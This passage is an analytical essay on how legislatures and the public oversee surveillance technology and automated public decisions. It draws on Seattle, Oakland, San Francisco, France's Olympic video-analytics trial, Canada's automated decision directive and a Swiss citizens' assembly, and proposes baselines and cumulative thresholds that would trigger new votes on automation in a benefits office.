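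*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, describes the city's surveillance technology law. A department writes a report on what a surveillance tool will collect and how it could affect residents. The city posts the report online, along with a proposed policy for using the tool, at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the elected council, considers them. The Board should adopt the policy only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy protects civil liberties. Afterwards, the department must report regularly on how it used the tool and whether it worked.

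Councils have hardly ever refused. The fact sheet lists one permanent rejection in seven Californian jurisdictions over five and a half years, and no order to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara County introduced policies covering more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places averaged about ten policies each. That is very roughly one refusal in 190. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists five groups of technologies, and the council approved all five.

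So few refusals could mean that councils approve whatever the police want. They could also mean that departments revise their proposals before the vote, or never propose what they expect councils to refuse. The fact sheet favours the second explanation and says that public comments usually led to several amendments. The police chief of Davis, one of the seven places, told the fact sheet's compilers that the council had approved most of what he asked for, and that the real goal was to disclose what his department had. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the first draft of each policy with the version that passed, and by counting the proposals that departments withdrew.

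Some votes look more like a formality. In 2021, Seattle's council approved a police report on surveillance that an intelligence sergeant had called "not accurate" in internal emails the year before (Bick, 2024). In 2023, it unanimously approved six police technologies, and community members complained that it had ignored the recommendations of the city's own advisers (South Seattle Emerald, *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies*, 2023).

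Seattle has also approved one system in steps. In October 2024 the council authorised a trial of police cameras, with evaluations required in 2026 and 2027. The city's working group on surveillance had described public comments on the plan as "overwhelmingly negative", The Urbanist reports. In September 2025, before the first evaluation was due, the council voted 7 to 2 to extend the cameras to three more areas and to let police watch the transport department's traffic cameras, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025).

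In autumn 2025, Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, a citizens' body that reviews surveillance proposals, voted 4 to 2 against expanding the city's network of plate readers and other police cameras (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). A council committee then failed to pass the plan. In December the full council approved it 7 to 1 (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025). Two commissioners had already resigned because they thought the commission and the council were moving towards mass surveillance.

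A council can overrule its advisory commission without making public participation a token exercise, because voters elected the council and not the commission. Flock Safety, which sells the cameras, reports in *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) that supporters in Oakland included Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation. People who send in comments are seldom typical of a city, so a council can reasonably doubt that they speak for everyone. If Seattle had also surveyed a random sample of residents, outsiders could tell whether the council had ignored the public or only the most vocal people in it.

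Under local surveillance laws, places have followed the duty to report less consistently than the duty to vote. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in 50 to 60% of places an average of two and a half years after their laws passed. The inactive ones were mostly small and may have bought nothing to review. Belfer Center's 2021 review, *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, covers 16 laws. Fifteen required yearly reports, but the reviewer could find reports for 2020 from only five places.

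San Francisco's auditors found that 31 technologies in use when the law passed in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. Departments may keep using an older tool until the Board decides, so they lose nothing by delaying. In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the law. Police can now try a new technology for up to a year before proposing a policy, and can keep using it while they wait for the Board's decision. That December the Board loosened the law further by requiring reports every two years instead of every year.

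### Two hundred and eighty-four cancellations

Since 2025, many American towns have refused license plate readers they had earlier accepted. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over the cameras, lists 284 local governments that had cancelled or not renewed a contract by 22 October 2026 (Newburgh, New York, appears twice). The anti-surveillance group Secure Justice counted 90 in August alone, according to TechSpot. These governments are still a small minority. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that Flock Safety, the largest target of the campaigns, had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

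Only 22 places had a special ordinance in 2022, so unless such laws have since become more than ten times as common, most of these cancellations came from ordinary council votes or from a police chief or sheriff who gave up the cameras. Residents had heard about officers misusing the data and feared that it was helping federal agents to deport people. In Mountain View, California, an audit found that federal agencies had searched the city's data without the police department's knowledge, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract in February 2026. San Diego has an ordinance, and its council had also voted unanimously to shut off its readers by mid-November, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) on the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

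These towns didn't need an expiry date to change course. Of the 30 cancellations the institute lists for October, 21 ended a contract early. Stopping was also easy, because the police could go back to working as they had a few years before. Union Township in Ohio decided to cover its cameras with bags until someone took the cameras down. The hypothetical benefits office couldn't stop using its software so easily after it had cut its caseworkers from ten to one.

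### A law with an end date

If a law allowing a system has an expiry date, supporters need a majority to keep the system, whereas under an ordinary law opponents need one to stop it. France set an expiry date for algorithmic video surveillance, in which software searches camera footage for signs of danger. A May 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed it as an experiment at sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025.

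Supporters tried to extend the experiment through a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out the extension because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, explains. The experiment's deadline had already passed, so the permission lapsed.

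The government put the extension into another bill, for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, rejected *Amendement N° CL7* (2025), from the Socialists, which would have removed the extension, and *Amendement N° CL45* (2025), which would have ended it a year earlier. The Greens proposed allowing the software only from September 2029 to March 2030, and pointed out that the government's end date fell years before the Games.

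The 2027 date became law, but a 2026 bill proposed moving it to 31 December 2030, more than seven and a half years after the start of an experiment planned for 22 months. The Senate's version would also have covered certain buildings and places, and deputies tried to restore that version with an amendment in the Assemblée nationale.

The end date forced Parliament to vote again and gave opponents a date on which to make their case. An expert committee, deputies and the Senate also evaluated the trial. But a short trial can provide the argument for a longer one. One deputy who had held hearings on the Olympics bill said there had been too little time to deploy the software properly in 2024. If a legislature wants a trial to be able to fail, it has to say beforehand what result would count as failure.

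An end date also works only if authorities obey it. *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) records a deputy saying in debate that some towns already used such software illegally.

### Duties that grow with the risk

Canada's federal government assesses automated decision systems instead of putting them to a vote. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to answer a questionnaire about a system before using it and to publish the results. The questionnaire has 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it, according to a Government of Canada presentation. The score determines the system's impact level, and higher levels carry more duties. A draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, required outside expert review at higher levels but not at the lowest.

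The directive covers software that supports decisions as well as software that makes them, so it would apply to the benefits office from step two, when the software starts to flag files. The department must update its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The scheduled updates matter more for gradual delegation, because only they would be likely to catch the staff cut at step five.

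The department scores itself, and the public can read the result but cannot refuse the system. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, listed scope, periodic reviews, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. Similar duties could still support a vote by giving legislators a document that departments must keep up to date.

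### Forty people over two weekends

A citizens' assembly is a group of people whom organisers choose partly at random to learn about a subject, discuss it and make recommendations. In November 2025 a Swiss university, EPFL, held one on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 people from those 177, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population.

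The weights made a difference, as 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. But weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend two weekends discussing AI. People who distrust public institutions or can't get time off are probably the least likely to come, and they may have the most to say about automated decisions.

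Participants wrote 20 proposals, including one for a federal AI office. They said they did not support AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on its ability to decide autonomously. But nobody had asked them about a particular office or system, so they neither approved nor refused anything. A university, not a ministry, had convened them, and they could only present their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received".

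Elsewhere, governments have mostly just been advised to hold an assembly. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee on AI called for one in its first report, as one of 85 recommendations, and again in June 2026. According to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair was then still urging the government to set one up. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a permanent assembly that is also only a proposal.

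People who depend on benefits have even less say. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, from the AUTO-WELF research project in eight European countries, concludes that caseworkers and the people affected are rarely involved in designing or introducing these systems. An assembly of claimants, caseworkers and taxpayers could review one office's use of automation in a weekend, and a minister could promise in advance to publish a reply to each recommendation.

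### Judging the total

In Seattle, the police need a new council vote for a "material change" to a surveillance technology, which includes new capabilities and uses that the council has not approved. The City of Seattle's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) applies this test to replacement tracking devices and finds no material change. The test covers one technology at a time, and it doesn't add up small changes or count how many decisions have passed to software across a department.

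The public would need a fixed baseline to judge the total change. Each year, an authority could publish the share of its decisions that software made without human judgement, next to the share in a stated starting year. None of the arrangements described above requires this, and it is unclear whether any authority does it. Some offices probably record automation rates for their own managers, and so would already have much of the data.

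The starting year should be as early as the records allow. An office that had automated 60% of its decisions by 2026 and started counting then would report none of that change. The definition of a human decision should also stay the same. For example, it could require that someone with the power to change the decision examined the evidence before it took effect. An independent auditor could check whether review was only nominal by adding letters with deliberate errors to the caseworkers' pile and removing them before anyone posted them. If the caseworkers caught only a few, the published share would need correcting.

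One figure isn't enough, as the benefits office shows. Suppose its caseworkers check every letter they have time for.

| Step | Choices about whom to review that software makes | Stopped payments that nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Files move onto computers | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Software flags files that break a fixed rule | Some | 0% |
| 3. A risk score ranks all claimants | 100% | 0% |
| 4. Letters go out unless a caseworker cancels them | 100% | 0% |
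| 5. Ten caseworkers become one | 100% | 86% |

If the office published only the right-hand column, its figures would show no change until step five. From step four on, the payment stops unless someone intervenes, but neither column changes at that step. To show that change, the office would need a third figure, the share of decisions that take effect if nobody acts.

Once there is a baseline, a law can set thresholds that trigger a new vote. Such thresholds could apply to the office in the earlier example, which closes another 4% of its cases without a human each year and reaches 80% after 20 years.

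| Rule | Years in which legislators would vote |
|---|---|
| The share rises by 10 points or more in one year | None |
| The share has risen by 10 points or more since the last vote | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 |
| The share passes 25%, 50% and 75% | 7, 13 and 19 |
| Regular reauthorisation every five years | 5, 10, 15 and 20 |

A rule about single steps never applies to this office. The second rule does, but it could still lead legislators to consider only the latest 12 points each time. In year 18 they should vote on the whole change from 0% to 72%, not on the change from 60% to 72%. Voting on the whole change would also deal with the problem that a majority can approve every step towards an arrangement that everyone would reject. Officials could avoid the third rule for years by stopping at 24%, although the public might want them to stop there. Regular reauthorisation is harder to avoid because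 it doesn't depend on the office's own figures.

A vote gives legislators a real choice only if the office can carry out a refusal. Suppose they tell the benefits office to go back to checking every letter. Checking the 860 letters a month that now go unchecked would take 860 hours, so the office would need seven more trained caseworkers. If it can't find them, legislators will probably renew the system whatever they think of it, because otherwise nobody would get paid properly. A law could require the office to keep some of those staff or train others, but the office would then lose part of the savings that justified the software.

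The French trial had an end date but not regular reauthorisation. No legislature appears to have tried a fixed baseline or a cumulative threshold. An office could publish the figures for a few years before anyone tied a vote to them.

### Who pays for the wait

San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave the city one year to review its existing surveillance technology. By July 2023, none of the more than 300 items had completed the process, so the council extended the deadline by three years (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*).

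Delay can also hurt people who would gain from the software. Suppose a benefits office receives 500 applications a month and a new system would cut the wait from eight weeks to two. If a review takes a year, 6,000 people each wait six extra weeks. But if the system would wrongly reject one applicant in 50, the review spares 120 people a wrongful rejection. Neither group can easily come to a hearing, because most of them don't yet know they will apply.

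Organised groups do take part in these decisions. In Ann Arbor, Hartford, St. Louis and Miami Beach, police opposed proposed ordinances from the start, and none of the ordinances reached the mayor's desk, according to Lawfare. Campaigners against plate readers are also well organised, while people the cameras helped may not be. Stieber (2026) reports in *Growing number of cities getting rid of Flock cameras* that Tempe, Arizona, ended its contract while saying the cameras had helped its police solve crimes. Refusals can also spread. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, called the readers "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them.

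San Francisco puts a device that anonymously counts people entering a park through the same process as a drone that could recognise faces. The city's auditors recommended considering a system like that of nearby San Jose, where the council votes only on high-risk uses and a privacy office can approve the rest. Sorting by risk would save time for staff and the people waiting. But if officials rated each step by itself, a benefits office could make five low-risk changes without ever needing a vote. Officials would therefore have to rate each new step together with all the earlier ones.
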